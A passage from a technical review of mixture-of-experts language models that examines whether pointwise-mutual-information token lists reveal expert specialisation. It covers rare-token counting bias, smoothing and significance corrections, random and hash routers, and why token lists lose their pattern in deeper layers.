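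For each solution, the team took the smallest set of most-used experts that filled 80% of the slots. It then measured the overlap between two sets as the number of experts in both, divided by the number in either. Solutions to the same problem by different models overlapped by about 60%, as did solutions to different problems by the same model. Repeated attempts by one model at one problem overlapped far more. These patterns held in every layer and for cut-offs other than 80%.

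So who wrote a solution matters about as much as which problem it solves. The team didn't report the overlap when both the writer and the problem differ, and without it we can't tell how much either contributes. The 60% is also hard to interpret because chance overlap depends on the size of the sets. If each set held three quarters of the experts, two random sets would also overlap by about 60%.

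All the texts were competition mathematics, so the test provides little evidence about whether experts specialise in mathematics as opposed to, say, law. It does count against the idea that the experts used for a solution mainly reflect its mathematical content. But the writer's influence may still fit human labels, such as "writes in short numbered steps", because reasoning models differ in the length, formatting and frequent phrases of their solutions.

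### Prompts and answers

A second test followed routing from a prompt into the model's answer. Wang and colleagues gave Ling-mini, a model trained to follow instructions, three kinds of paired requests:

- explain two different concepts in the same style
- explain one concept in plain language and in mathematical language
- solve problems from AIME, another mathematics competition, in different languages

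They counted how often each expert was used in each text and compared the two sets of frequencies using cosine similarity, first on the prompts and then on longer and longer stretches of the answers.

Expert use was nearly identical on all the paired prompts. During the answers, it stayed similar for some pairs and diverged sharply for others, and routing on the prompts did not predict which pairs would diverge. This is less surprising given that a request to answer in another language may change only a few words of the prompt but every word of the answer. The test covers only one model and very few requests.

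Researchers usually compute the token-expert counts for PMI on existing text. If the mix of hidden states changes when a model starts writing, the loads and token preferences measured on that text may not hold when it generates its own. Unrelated prompts can also use nearly identical experts in deep layers, according to the same paper.

### A standing committee

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, report a different pattern, one we would not expect if experts divided the work by subject. They sorted the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, into nine domains such as physics, law and business, and the humanities. For each question, they recorded the weight the router gave each expert at the last token, then averaged these weights by domain.

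To form a layer's "standing committee", the team took the experts that rank in the top k in more than 80% of the domains and kept those with the best combinations of high average rank and low variation between domains.

| Model | Selected experts | Overlap between domains | Gini coefficient | Committee size | Committee's share of routing weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 8 of 64 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 1–3 | 14.5–44.0% |
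| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 of 64 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 1–4 | 20.4–70.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 1–5 | 14.2–67.0% |

The overlap is the same measure as in the HMMT test, applied to each domain's top k experts. The Gini coefficient is 0 if all experts have equal weight and approaches 1 as the weight concentrates in a few experts. Four experts in layer 19 of DeepSeek-V2-Lite have the highest share, 70.5%, even though that model also has two shared experts meant to handle common work.

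The choice of the last token probably explains much of this. Multiple-choice prompts tend to end in the same way, with the model always about to output an option. The hidden states should therefore be similar whatever the subject, and by the first proposition the routing should be similar too. Concentration this strong would also be hard to reconcile with load balancing if it held at ordinary positions. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suggest that committees reflect information shared by the hidden states, perhaps from common syntax in the test questions.

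Wang, Xu and colleagues repeated the analysis with DeepSeek-V2-Lite on 1,000 samples of web text in ten languages. They again found small committees, with 12 to 66% of the routing weight, and concluded that the phenomenon doesn't depend on the exam format. But most of the members changed. In the 14 layers for which the paper reports both results, only 8 of the 28 committee members on web text were also in the exam committee for the same layer. Random choice would give about one, so there is a stable core, but it is much smaller than the word "standing" suggests.

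The team also masked the committee in one layer at a time. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 39% to between 3 and 12% in the three layers it highlights, and the share of unanswered questions rose from 3% to over a third. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so the damaged model could probably no longer answer in the required form. The team acknowledges that it did not mask random or equally busy experts for comparison.

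### What a token list would then describe

On the geometric view, an expert's PMI list roughly describes the part of hidden-state space that the router assigns to that expert. "Said" and "explained" appear together because their vectors are close in the directions the router uses. Even a random router matrix would tend to send nearby vectors to the same expert, so it could produce fairly coherent lists. The expert need not do anything distinctive with its tokens for its list to be coherent.

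*Self-Routing* comes close to testing this. Its model has no learned router and takes the expert scores directly from chosen coordinates of the hidden state, and its experts still get recognisable token lists. But training can shape the hidden states to suit this rule, so the result doesn't show that they would be arranged this way in a model without experts.

The parts of space assigned to different experts are not neatly separate, either. Tian, Xu and Li (*Beyond Geometric Complementarity*, 2026) studied six models, summarising the hidden states that each expert receives by their 128 main directions. On average, two experts' directions differed about as much as one expert's directions differed from those of small neighbourhoods within the hidden states it receives. Yet the directions of a token's selected experts fitted its hidden state better than those of other experts with similar loads,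 which typically left 28% more of it unexplained. The measure ignores differences in the average position of each expert's tokens, which a linear router could also use.

### Labels that predict routing

The main reply to this view is that human labels predict what experts respond to. Herbst and colleagues checked this in their trigger-and-target test, using new sentences written from the labels. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", for example, "the" should trigger the expert, which should then promote "room". They tried 20 cases for each of 30 experts in OLMoE. In most cases the expert was among the eight that contributed most to the target word, and in 80% of cases the router did not select it on sentences written for other experts. OLMoE selects only eight experts per token, so a place in the top eight shows little more than that the router chose the expert. The contrast with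 the other sentences is still good evidence that the labels predict routing.

*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) sets a harder test, with 15 passages in which the router selects an expert and 85 in which it never does. The paper's own labels come from the 45 sparse-autoencoder features that contribute most to an expert's selection. For each feature, a language model receives passages where the expert was selected and passages where it wasn't. It then writes one description covering all 45 features.

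| Basis for the prediction | F1, gpt-oss-20b | F1, OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering yes | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| The expert's 100 most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Labels made by Herbst and colleagues' method | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Labels made from 45 features | 0.49 | 0.60 |

These figures can't be compared with Herbst's scores above 0.8, which came from a balanced and therefore easier test. The token lists used raw counts, and ranking tokens by PMI might work better. Some of the improvement also comes from having a language model interpret the evidence, since on gpt-oss-20b, labels written from pairs of adjacent tokens and labels written from whole passages both scored 0.42.

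The better labels describe experts as mixtures of subjects. For each expert, Lasy and colleagues took the 20 most predictive features and counted how many of about 50 clusters of meaning they fell into. The average was 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE. An expert with a single subject would score 1, and features picked at random would score about 16.6. One expert responds to both C preprocessor directives and "spices and herbs". They suggest that unrelated features can share an expert with little downside because they rarely occur together.

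Router scores also contain information about behaviours that people can name. *Routes of Reasoning* (2026) trained a linear classifier to recognise what a model was doing at each step of its reasoning, using only the 128 router scores for one token in one layer. The classifier reached an F1 of 0.608, compared with 0.658 for a classifier given the hidden state and 0.096 for always guessing the most common behaviour. But it combines all 128 scores, so this result doesn't mean any single expert has a simple label.

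These findings conflict with the broader claim that specialisation resists interpretation, which is too strong for single experts on ordinary text. The claim may hold better for text that models generate. Herbst's and Lasy's teams scored their labels on existing or specially written passages, and Wang and colleagues found routing hardest to predict in a model's own answers. The findings are consistent with the two propositions, which don't cover whether the directions a router uses have human names. They are also consistent with the HMMT result, because every expert in a layer could have an accurate label and the overall mix used for a solution could still depend heavily on the writer's style.

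## Whether the associations are real or an effect of counting

All three views assume that the tokens at the top of an expert's list go to that expert more often than they would by chance. A PMI ranking does not guarantee this, because the score depends only on proportions. A token that appeared once and went to the expert gets the same score as one that appeared 1,000 times and went there every time.

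### Why rare tokens rise to the top

Linguists ran into this problem as soon as they began using PMI. Church and Hanks excluded word pairs that occurred five times or fewer because such small counts made the scores unstable. *Distributional Measures as Proxies for Semantic Relatedness* (2012) warns that infrequent events get higher scores than they should, and *Improving Pointwise Mutual Information (PMI) by Incorporating Significant Co-occurrence* attributes this to PMI not accounting for the absolute amount of evidence. In music, chords that occur together in a pattern only once can also get a fairly high score, according to *Beneath (or beyond) the surface* (2020).

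The maximum PMI between two words is higher when the words are rare, a further bias that PMI between a word and an expert does not have. *Multilingual Multiword Expressions* (2016) shows that two words that only ever occur together have a PMI of log2(1/p), where p is the probability of either word. That is about 10 bits for words that occur once in 1,000 positions and 20 bits for words that occur once in a million. The maximum PMI between a word and an expert depends only on the expert's load, so it is the same for "would" and "Jesolo", but "Jesolo" is much more likely to reach it by chance.

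If the router ignored the token, an expert with load p would receive all n occurrences of a type with probability pⁿ. With even loads, p is one half in a model that selects 16 of 32 experts, so one in eight of the types that occur three times would go to a given expert every time. In a text with 8,000 such types, about 1,000 would tie for the highest possible PMI with each expert. In a model that selects 8 of 128 experts, only about two would. The table shows how many types out of 8,000 would reach the maximum for one expert by chance, also assuming even loads.

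| Occurrences of each type | 16 of 32 experts | 4 of 32 | 8 of 128 | 4 of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 250 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 125 | 31 | 8 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 16 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 250 | 0.2 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |
| 10 | 8 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |

A type can also reach an expert most of the time, though not always, by chance alone. If the expert receives half of all tokens, a type that occurs 20 times has a 0.6% chance of reaching it at least 16 times. Among 8,000 such types, about 47 would seem to prefer the expert by at least four to one.

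These figures are also based on the assumption that each occurrence is an independent draw, but repeats within one document are not independent. A holiday listing may mention "Jesolo" ten times in nearly identical sentences. The hidden states will be nearly identical, so the router will keep sending the token to the same experts. Survey statisticians correct for such clusters by counting n occurrences with correlation ρ as only n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. If ρ is 0.5, ten mentions of "Jesolo" count as 1.8. The number of different documents containing a token is therefore a better measure of the evidence than the number of occurrences.

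The lists of Zhang and colleagues come from the kind of model most exposed to counting effects, one that selects 16 of 32 experts, and the paper states no minimum count. Luck alone is still a poor explanation for the lists, because it would rarely produce a coherent one. If one rare token in 20 were a place name, five tokens drawn at random would all be place names about once in three million draws. A coherent list needs either a real regularity in the routing or someone choosing among tied tokens. The second is plausible, because the paper gives no rule for breaking ties, and 1,000 tokens tied at the ceiling would include about 50 place names, enough to fill ten lists of five.

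The model's vocabulary is somewhat reassuring. The team used byte-pair encoding to build a vocabulary of about 32,000 entries shared by English and German. A whole word gets its own entry only if it is frequent in the text used to build the vocabulary. If "Jarzembowski" has its own entry, it must have been fairly common in the training data, though it may still have been rare in the text that the team counted.

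### Corrections and their costs

The obvious remedy is a minimum count. With V types and E experts, the expected number of lucky ties in a whole layer is V × E × pⁿ, so keeping it below one requires

$$n>\frac{\log(VE)}{\log(1/p)}$$

For 8,000 types, this means at least 18 occurrences when the model selects 16 of 32 experts, 6 when it selects 4 of 32, and 5 when it selects 8 of 128. These are bare minimums, since they guard only against ties at the ceiling. A minimum count also hides any expert that specialises in rare vocabulary, such as drug names, unless there is enough text for those tokens to reach the minimum.

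Normalised PMI lowers the scores of rare tokens, but it does not account for chance. If an expert receives half the tokens in a text of 10 million, a type that occurs once and goes to that expert has an nPMI of 0.043. A type that goes there 600 times out of 1,000 has an nPMI of only 0.019, although random routing would almost never produce that result.

Smoothing adjusts the counts or the scores. *Dirichlet-Smoothed Word Embeddings for Low-Resource Settings* (2020) describes three smoothing methods for word pairs. One, by Levy and colleagues, raises every type's frequency to a power below one before converting it to a probability. This makes rare types look more common than they are, which lowers their PMI. It also makes common types look rarer, so they get positive scores even if the router assigns them to experts at random, and a score of zero no longer indicates independence.

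Another version, by Pantel and Lin, multiplies PMI by a discount. A token is nearly always rarer than an expert, so for token-expert pairs the discount is

$$\delta(x,e)=\frac{n(x,e)}{n(x,e)+1}\cdot\frac{n(x)}{n(x)+1}$$

The discount factor is one quarter for a token that occurs once and goes to the expert. In the earlier worked example, discounting would cut the PMI of "Jesolo" from 2 bits to 0.5 and that of "would" only from 1.85 to 1.76.

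Dirichlet smoothing, the remaining version, adds imaginary observations to the real ones. For experts, a natural way to do this is to give every token type m extra occurrences and distribute them according to the experts' loads:

$$\tilde p(e\mid x)=\frac{n(x,e)+m\,p(e)}{n(x)+m}$$

In the worked example, setting m to 20 gives "would" a score of 1.45 bits, "the" 0.26 and "Jesolo" 0.19. A score of zero still means that the token goes to the expert as often as the expert's load predicts. However, someone has to choose m, and a large m also hides real associations between rare tokens and experts.

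The log-likelihood ratio, which Ted Dunning introduced to text analysis in 1993, measures the strength of the evidence directly. It sorts all positions into four cells, according to whether they hold the token and whether they go to the expert. It then compares each observed count O with the count C expected under independence:

$$G^2=2\sum_{\text{cells}}O\,\ln\frac{O}{C}$$

The result is 76 for "would", 8.2 for "the" and 2.8 for "Jesolo". A single comparison needs 3.84 to be significant at the 5% level, so "Jesolo" fails. But the table for one layer of gpt-oss-20b has 6.4 million cells, and hundreds of thousands of them could pass that test by chance. A strict correction for the number of comparisons raises the threshold to about 33, and only "would" passes.

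A high ratio shows that an association exists, not that it is strong. Doubling the text doubles the ratio if the proportions stay the same, so very common tokens with slight preferences rank highest when the text is long. The test also treats occurrences as independent, so ten mentions of "Jesolo" in one holiday listing would raise its ratio to about 28.

Weighting PMI by the joint probability gives a similar order to Dunning's statistic, because the weighted score is proportional to the contribution of one of the statistic's four cells. It has the same bias towards function words, and chance still inflates the averages for a whole layer. In gpt-oss-20b with even loads, every type that occurs once contributes at the full 3 bits, so if such types make up 1% of the text, they add 0.03 bits to the mutual information. The random-expert baseline of Herbst and colleagues removes this kind of excess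 from the scores of whole experts.

Shuffling applies the same idea to individual tokens. It keeps the text and the record of selected experts but pairs them at random, then recalculates every list. The token counts and loads don't change, so a thousand shuffles show what chance can produce in that text, including ties. The experts selected for all occurrences of a type within one document should stay together and be swapped, as a group, with those of another group of the same size. Shuffling single positions would break up the ten mentions of "Jesolo" and underestimate what chance can produce.

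Replication needs fewer assumptions. The researcher makes the lists from one corpus and scores the same tokens again on another. The scores of tokens that were listed by chance fall back towards zero. If the second corpus comes from other sources, so do the scores of tokens that were listed because of a single holiday site. The method requires a second corpus large enough to contain the rare tokens.

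Lasy and colleagues counted which experts each token type was routed to most often in one set of text, then used the counts to predict routing in another. The predictions had an F1 of 0.56 in a middle layer of OLMoE and 0.30 in one of gpt-oss-20b. Both models select one expert in eight, so predicting every expert at every position would score about 0.22. Adding the previous token raised the scores to 0.63 and 0.36. The associations are plainly real in the OLMoE layer but weak in the gpt-oss-20b layer. However, these scores are for the whole table of counts, and the pairs at the top of a PMI list come from its least reliable cells.

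### Routers that learned nothing

A list can pass all of these tests even if the router did not learn to specialise. In the first layers, a hidden state is still close to the token's embedding, the vector that represents the token's type at the model's input. Training places similar words close together in this space, even in models without experts. The bound that Wang and colleagues proved for router scores holds for any matrix, including a random one, so a random router also tends to keep similar words together.

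The effect is easiest to calculate when the router selects one of two experts. Its choice then depends on which side of a plane the hidden state falls. If the plane's direction is random, two vectors at an angle θ go to the same expert with probability 1 − θ/180°. That is 80% for vectors 36° apart and 50% for vectors at right angles. An untrained router could therefore send "Freiburg" and "Kaliningrad" to the same expert. Shuffling and replication would both confirm the association, because the router's fixed matrix sorts every text in the same way.

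Trained routers differ from random ones. Wang and colleagues found that the rows of trained routers line up with the main directions of the hidden states, and that these routers are less confident when the words of a text are shuffled or reversed. These findings leave open whether coherent lists depend on how training changed the routers.

Under hash routing, tokens can have high PMI with an expert without forming a coherent group. In *Hash Layers For Large Sparse Models* (2021), Roller, Sukhbaatar and colleagues replaced the learned router in one layer of a model trained on Reddit discussions with a fixed table that assigns each token type to one of 64 experts. Every token therefore has the maximum possible PMI with its expert. If the table is random, each expert's list of high-PMI tokens is a random assortment of words.

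| How the layer picks an expert | Validation perplexity |
|---|---|
| No experts, ordinary feed-forward block | 24.90 |
| Learned router | 23.65 |
| Random table | 23.22 |
| Random table with more even loads | 23.16 |
| Table that puts similar tokens together | 23.90 |
| Table that spreads similar tokens out | 23.17 |
| Position in the text | 25.07 |

Lower perplexity is better, so the random table beat the learned router. The table that grouped similar tokens would have given the most coherent lists, but it performed worst of the four token-based tables. Roller and colleagues suggest that experts are most useful for making fine distinctions between similar tokens, which works best if those tokens go to different experts. On this evidence, a neat list of place names is not a sign that the layer is dividing its work well.

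Learned routing did better in some of their comparisons, scoring 23.00 against 23.21 when the model had five expert layers with 16 experts each, and 31.76 against 32.32 on Wikipedia text with a vocabulary of 267,739 entries. The team also trained a router whose only input was the token type. It scored 23.43, slightly better than the ordinary learned router. These models were small by current standards, but DeepSeek uses hash routing in the first layers of V4, which suggests that the lesson still holds there.

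A frozen random router is closer to ordinary routing because it reads the hidden state. In *Towards an empirical understanding of MoE design choices*, Fan, Messmer and Jaggi (2024) trained small models that select two of four experts. On English web text, perplexity was 22.63 with a learned router and 22.69 with one frozen at its random starting values. When they drew a new random router at every training step, perplexity rose to 26.88. Each figure comes from a single run.

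*Self-Routing* reports the same pattern with eight experts. Perplexity on Wikipedia text was 26.7 with a learned router, 27.0 with a fixed random projection and 34.6 when experts were chosen at random each time, which was worse than the 33.6 of a model without experts. Experts evidently need to receive similar inputs consistently, but a fixed random projection achieves this almost as well as a learned router.

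Fan and colleagues point out that a model's embeddings can adjust to a frozen router during training. *Self-Routing* provides direct evidence of this, from a version that reads expert scores from randomly chosen coordinates of the hidden state. After training, those coordinates separated the tokens of different experts more clearly than other coordinates did. Coherent lists from a model trained around a frozen router could therefore reflect learned specialisation.

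A cleaner control applies a random router to a finished model, with no further training. An ordinary model without experts is the best choice, because its training could not have arranged the hidden states to suit a router. If random routers produce lists of associated tokens as coherent as those from trained routers, coherence is not evidence of specialisation. The test takes little compute because it needs only the hidden states and runs no experts.

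Hidden states share a large common component, so a random router will favour the same few experts for almost every token. Adding a separate constant to each expert's score can match the loads to those of the learned router. The loads need to match because an expert's load sets its maximum PMI. None of these studies compares PMI lists from learned and random routers in this way, so nobody yet knows how much of the coherence in Zhang and colleagues' first layer would also appear with a random router.

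Another test checks whether the experts have adapted to the tokens they get. *Expert Divergence Learning for MoE-based Language Models* (2026) shuffled the rows of a trained router, one layer at a time, in models with 15 billion parameters. Perplexity rose whichever layer it shuffled, though by different amounts. The shuffle only changes which expert receives each list of tokens, so that expert 5, say, receives the tokens that used to go to expert 9. Since the model gets worse even though that layer's lists keep the same contents, the match between experts and tokens is real, but it can't be detected from the lists alone.

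A trustworthy method should also find specialisation where it is known to exist. Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026) provide such a case in *MoE Routing Testbed*, where they note that the field has no widely accepted measure of specialisation. They trained small models on Wikipedia in eight languages with largely distinct scripts. A reference router reserves four of 32 experts for each language, while tokens shared by several languages, such as digits, can go to any expert. A distinctively Thai token should then have a PMI of 3 bits with each of the four Thai experts if the loads are even. If the calculation gives a different value, it has a fault. This check is a weak test of whether the method can detect specialisation by context, because the tokens themselves identify the language.

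### Which lists get printed, and who names them

Zhang and colleagues printed lists for six of the 32 experts in one layer. Suppose each expert has a one in ten chance of producing a list that seems coherent to a reader. A layer of 32 would yield about three such lists, and six encoder layers would yield about 19. Readers who see only the best lists cannot tell this case from one where most experts have a clear theme. The early tables for feed-forward experts have the same weakness.

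Choosing labels after seeing the lists also gives researchers more freedom to find patterns. The "Tech." list contains "JPEG" and "screen", and the "Computer" list contains "IO" and "monitors". A reader given all ten tokens in random order would struggle to sort them back into the two lists. The "Reaction" list, which includes "advocating" and "misunderstanding", would have fitted "Opinion" or "Debate" just as well, so its label can hardly be wrong and predicts little.

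Automatic labels can also be too narrow. Lasy and colleagues used ordinary passages to test descriptions made by Herbst and colleagues' method, and the descriptions of 19% of the experts in OLMoE scored exactly zero for this reason.

Topic-model researchers use a test called word intrusion to check whether the words in a list belong together. They take five words from the list, add one from another list and ask someone to spot the intruder. A random guess is right one time in six. When the test is used on an expert's tokens, the intruder should be about as frequent as the other five, or people could spot it by its frequency alone.

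### A procedure for lists that readers could trust

1. Decide on the layers, the score, the minimum count and the length of the lists before looking at any results. Publish the lists of all experts, or of a random sample.
2. Run the model on two corpora from different sources. At every position, save the token type, the selected experts and the document.
3. Test the code on a layer whose routing is known, such as one with a hash table or a reference router.
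4. Drop types that occur in too few documents of the first corpus. Treat the bound for lucky ties as a minimum number of documents, and preferably go well above it.
5. Rank the remaining types by PMI with load-weighted smoothing. Beside each token, print its count, its number of documents, the share of its occurrences that reach the expert and the expert's ceiling.
6. Shuffle the expert selections 1,000 times, keeping repeats within a document together. In each shuffle, record the highest score on each expert's list. Keep a token only if its real score exceeds that expert's highest score in at least 95% of the shuffles, which allows for the number of tokens tested.
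7. Score the surviving tokens again on the second corpus, and report both scores even where the second is much lower.
8. Make lists in the same way from at least 100 random routers with matching loads, using the hidden states of both the model itself and a comparable model without experts.
9. Give readers the real and random lists in mixed order, without saying which is which, and ask them to find intruders. Claim learned specialisation only where they do clearly better on the real lists.
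10. Write the labels from the first corpus, then use them to predict which passages in the second will reach each expert. Include selected and unselected passages roughly in proportion to the expert's load, and compare the result with always answering yes.

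## Why the lists lose their pattern in deeper layers

Even with careful counting, an expert in a deeper layer may have no tokens that pass the tests, or the tokens that pass may have nothing obvious in common. Zhang and colleagues ran into the second problem in 2022 when they looked beyond their first encoder layer. The expert may not specialise, but it may also respond to something other than the token, or combine several roles that a single list mixes together.

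### How averaging hides context

By the middle of a model, attention has mixed so much context into the hidden state that two occurrences of "would" can go to different experts. PMI still gives "would" a single score for each expert, because the count pools all of its occurrences. If c stands for the context, the share of a token's occurrences that reach an expert is an average over contexts:

$$p(e\mid x)=\sum_c p(c\mid x)\,p(e\mid x,c)$$

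Suppose an expert with a load of 12.5% receives "would" every time it appears in dialogue and never anywhere else. Within dialogue, the expert receives the token at eight times the rate expected from its load, which gives the maximum PMI of 3 bits. If 30% of the token's occurrences are in dialogue, the PMI pooled over all contexts is only 1.26 bits. If 12.5% are, the pooled PMI is zero, even though the routing rule is the same.

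A whole layer can look blank for this reason. Take a layer with two experts that selects one of them at each position, and a text that is half speech and half narration. One expert receives all the speech and the other all the narration. If every token type is equally common in both halves, then p(e|x) is 0.5 for every token, the same as p(e), and every PMI is zero. Yet knowing which expert processed a position reveals whether it was speech or narration, which is one full bit of information. The chain rule for mutual information separates the two parts:

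$$I(E;X,C)=I(E;X)+I(E;C\mid X)$$

The first term on the right is the information the token gives about the expert, and the second is the information the context adds once the token is known. In this example, the first term is 0 and the second is 1.

Real tokens are rarely spread so evenly. If 90% of the occurrences of "replied" are in narration, its PMI with the narration expert is 0.85 bits, even though the router responds only to narration. The expert's list would fill with words typical of stories, and a reader might well think the expert specialises in those words. So a deep expert can keep a clear list when its context has a distinctive vocabulary, as Java does, but not when the context uses the same words as other text, as the inside of a quotation does.

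The chain rule also limits what we can conclude when a list loses its pattern. A router is deterministic, so the token and the text before it determine which k experts are selected. If C is all the earlier text, the loads are even, and we count in slots, then the left-hand side of the chain rule is log2(E/k) in every layer, or 3 bits in gpt-oss-20b. Whenever the token's part shrinks, the context's part must grow by the same amount. This would happen even with a random router, so the growth is not evidence of a useful division of labour. To test for one, researchers need a narrower C, such as the sense of a word or the language of the text, chosen before they look at the routing.

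### The same token in different programs

Hayashi, Mukunoki and colleagues (2026) made the most detailed layer-by-layer measurements in *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation*. They asked Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which selects 8 of 256 routed experts in each of 40 layers, for a C function that sorts a million integers. Where the next token was uncertain, they continued the program separately from several candidates, producing 851 finished programs. They treated two programs as equivalent if they compiled to identical assembly code.

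The team then aligned pairs of programs. At each pair of matching positions, they divided the number of experts selected at both by the number selected at either. Random selection would give a ratio of 0.016.

| Layer | Same token, equivalent programs | Same token, different programs | Different tokens, different programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.828 | 0.709 | 0.101 |
| 8 | 0.664 | 0.495 | 0.190 |
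| 14 | 0.618 | 0.485 | 0.223 |
| 26 | 0.575 | 0.433 | 0.188 |
| 34 | 0.666 | 0.483 | 0.156 |
| 38 | 0.616 | 0.401 | 0.118 |

In the first layer, two occurrences of the same token in different programs shared between six and seven of their eight experts. At layer 26 they shared about five. Different tokens shared one or two experts in the first layer and about three at layer 14. So token type mattered most near the input, and the gap between same and different tokens was much narrower around the middle. Same-token overlap rose somewhat at layer 34 before falling to its lowest value at layer 38.

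Different tokens share experts partly because some experts receive many more positions than others. The figure of 0.016 assumes equal loads, but at layer 14 one expert received 67% of all positions and another received none. Two unrelated positions would both go to the first expert about 45% of the time. With equal loads, they would share an average of only 0.25 experts, counting all experts together. PMI divides by the load, so it would remove this part of the overlap.

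The experiment covers one model and one coding task. Using a single task probably makes the same-token figures too high, because all the programs answer the same request and a token such as "int" has nearly the same context in each. When Hayashi and colleagues followed 20 pairs of programs from the point where they split, same-token overlap, averaged over the layers, fell from 0.578 to 0.294 within 200 tokens. It might be lower still for unrelated texts. Routing did not differ detectably between the 30 layers with linear attention, a variant that needs less computation, and the 10 with ordinary attention.

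Overlap can be much lower when a word's meaning changes. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) describes a model with 1,024 experts in each of eight layers, where 86% of the experts selected for "bank" differed between a river context and a financial one. The few shared experts mostly handled determiners and other function words. This result covers one word in one model, but averaging is most misleading in cases like this because a PMI list would combine both meanings of "bank" in one entry.

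A list can also lose its pattern because the router gives its leading experts similar probabilities. In the same model, the highest probability given to any expert averaged 0.29 in the first layer and 0.09 in the last. When the leading experts are this close together, a trivial change in the hidden state can replace some of them. Two occurrences of a token with the same meaning could then go to different experts, and PMI would fall although no meaningful feature of the context had changed. The last router's probabilities were still far from uniform, with an entropy of 4.92 nats, the same as an even spread over about 137 of the 1,024 experts.

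### Late layers that treat all prompts alike

Wang and colleagues saw the influence of context grow with depth in gpt-oss-20b. They saw this with "apple", and got a similar result when they placed a six-token sentence in an everyday and a medical context. Each test used only one example, so they illustrate the effect rather than measure it.

They also measured how alike the hidden states within a text are. In gpt-oss-20b, the share of the hidden states' total squared length that lay along one common direction grew with depth. After layer 11, the hidden states became still more alike, but the router's scores did not. This fits the team's argument that load balancing trains routers to weaken shared directions.

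In the last layers, however, two unrelated prompts used the same experts: a 411-token question from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, and a 2,500-token Wikipedia passage about Wimbledon. To test how general this was, the team identified the 12 of 32 experts used most on a single handwritten paragraph and deleted the other 20 from the last two layers. Prediction error rose by less than 10% on prompts about four different subjects.

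Once the model began to answer the exam question, its expert use on the two texts diverged as the answer grew longer. The deleted experts mattered a great deal for predicting answers.

This lowers the ceiling on PMI. If 12 experts shared all the positions, their average load would be 33% and the ceiling would drop from 3 bits to about 1.6. If the same four experts took every position, each would have a load of 100% and every token would score zero. A blank list would then be correct, because the layer would not be sorting that text. The same layer could still produce informative lists from the model's answers.

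Wang and colleagues suspect that the effect comes from the fixed format in which gpt-oss begins its responses, because the last layers may already be preparing the same opening tokens for every prompt. Removing the chat formatting weakened the effect. Depth does not inevitably produce it. ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B, a model trained to follow instructions but not to reason at length, showed no comparable collapse, and in Trinity Mini the hidden states did not become more alike with depth. Repeating a text up to 12 times could force different subjects onto the same experts, even in models that normally keep them apart.

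Prompts are also a better guide to answers in some other models. In *Patterns behind Chaos*, Yu, Guan and colleagues (2025) recorded the experts selected in more than 24,000 requests to four models with 235 billion to a trillion parameters. The five busiest experts on the prompts included about 60% of the five busiest during the answers, and for the top twenty the figure was about 90%. This is compatible with the earlier finding that two similar prompts can lead to answers with quite different routing, because here each prompt was compared with its own answer. The result suggests that loads measured on existing text often carry over to generated text, but it doesn't show whether token preferences do too.

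### Neighbouring words and other languages

Neighbouring tokens share experts more often in deeper layers, probably because they share a context. Jiang and colleagues saw this in Mixtral, and Yu and colleagues saw it in much larger models. Yu and colleagues plotted how likely each expert was to follow any given expert at the next position. The plots for layers 17 and 43, but not those for layers 1 and 3, had a bright diagonal, which means that an expert selected for one token tended to be selected again for the next.

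Experts that are busy everywhere would appear as vertical lines in these plots, so load alone doesn't explain the diagonal. The paper doesn't report the diagonal's strength separately. It does report that the most likely 20% of experts account for between 47% (DeepSeek-V3) and 80% (Llama 4) of next-token selections, but those shares also include the busy experts.

When an expert receives a run of neighbouring words, it gets the commas and articles along with the informative words. As its runs become more varied, its mix of common tokens gets closer to the layer's average, so those tokens score near zero. Any theme is then visible only in rarer words, whose counts are the least reliable.

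Translation also changes the tokens while keeping the subject. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, ran the same reading-comprehension material through Qwen3-30B-A3B in many languages. They compared how often the model used each expert for each language in each layer. Expert use was most similar across languages in the middle layers and less similar towards both ends. Languages such as English, Chinese and Arabic share few tokens, so routing by token type alone would not produce this peak.

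The team also found that experts used mainly for one language were common in the early layers, rare in the middle and common again near the end. Lists for these experts should have a clear pattern, since most of their tokens would come from one language. Lists from the middle layers are more likely to mix languages, and a reader who knows only one of them could miss what the entries share.

To test whether the language-specific experts mattered, the team stopped the router from selecting them and gave the model mathematics problems in eight languages. The table gives accuracy in each language with that language's experts disabled.

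| Layers with disabled experts | Swahili (%) | Bengali (%) | Average of eight languages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 | 84.8 | 84.5 |
| Early | 6.8 | 53.6 | 73.1 |
| Middle | 48.0 | 84.0 | 83.6 |
| Late | 20.4 | 72.4 | 78.4 |

Disabling Swahili's experts in the early layers lowered accuracy in the other languages by only 1.6 points on average, so those experts were specific to Swahili. The comparison between depths is less reliable, because the middle layers contain fewer language-specific experts and disabling them removes less of the model. Chen and colleagues take the small effect of disabling them as a sign that the middle layers work independently of language. Disabling the same number of experts at each depth would be a fairer test.

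Earlier expert layers, as well as attention, separate a deep hidden state from its original token. In *Understanding Cross-Layer Contributions to Mixture-of-Experts Routing in LLMs*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) split each router's input into the contributions of earlier components in four models. Earlier expert layers usually contributed more to a routing decision than attention layers did. Some components kept influencing the routing over many later layers, and the use of certain experts correlated with the use of certain others in later layers.

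A router in a deep layer therefore receives a vector that earlier experts have largely rewritten. Context can still matter, because an expert can pass on, in altered form, information that attention added earlier. But the experts a token has already passed through can also help determine which ones it goes to next, and a list for a single layer doesn't show that influence.

### Lists that stay clear, or never were

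The OLMoE paper reports the opposite trend. Its vocabulary specialisation score, a form of p(e|x), was higher on average in later layers than in earlier ones. These figures count only the highest-scoring expert at each position.

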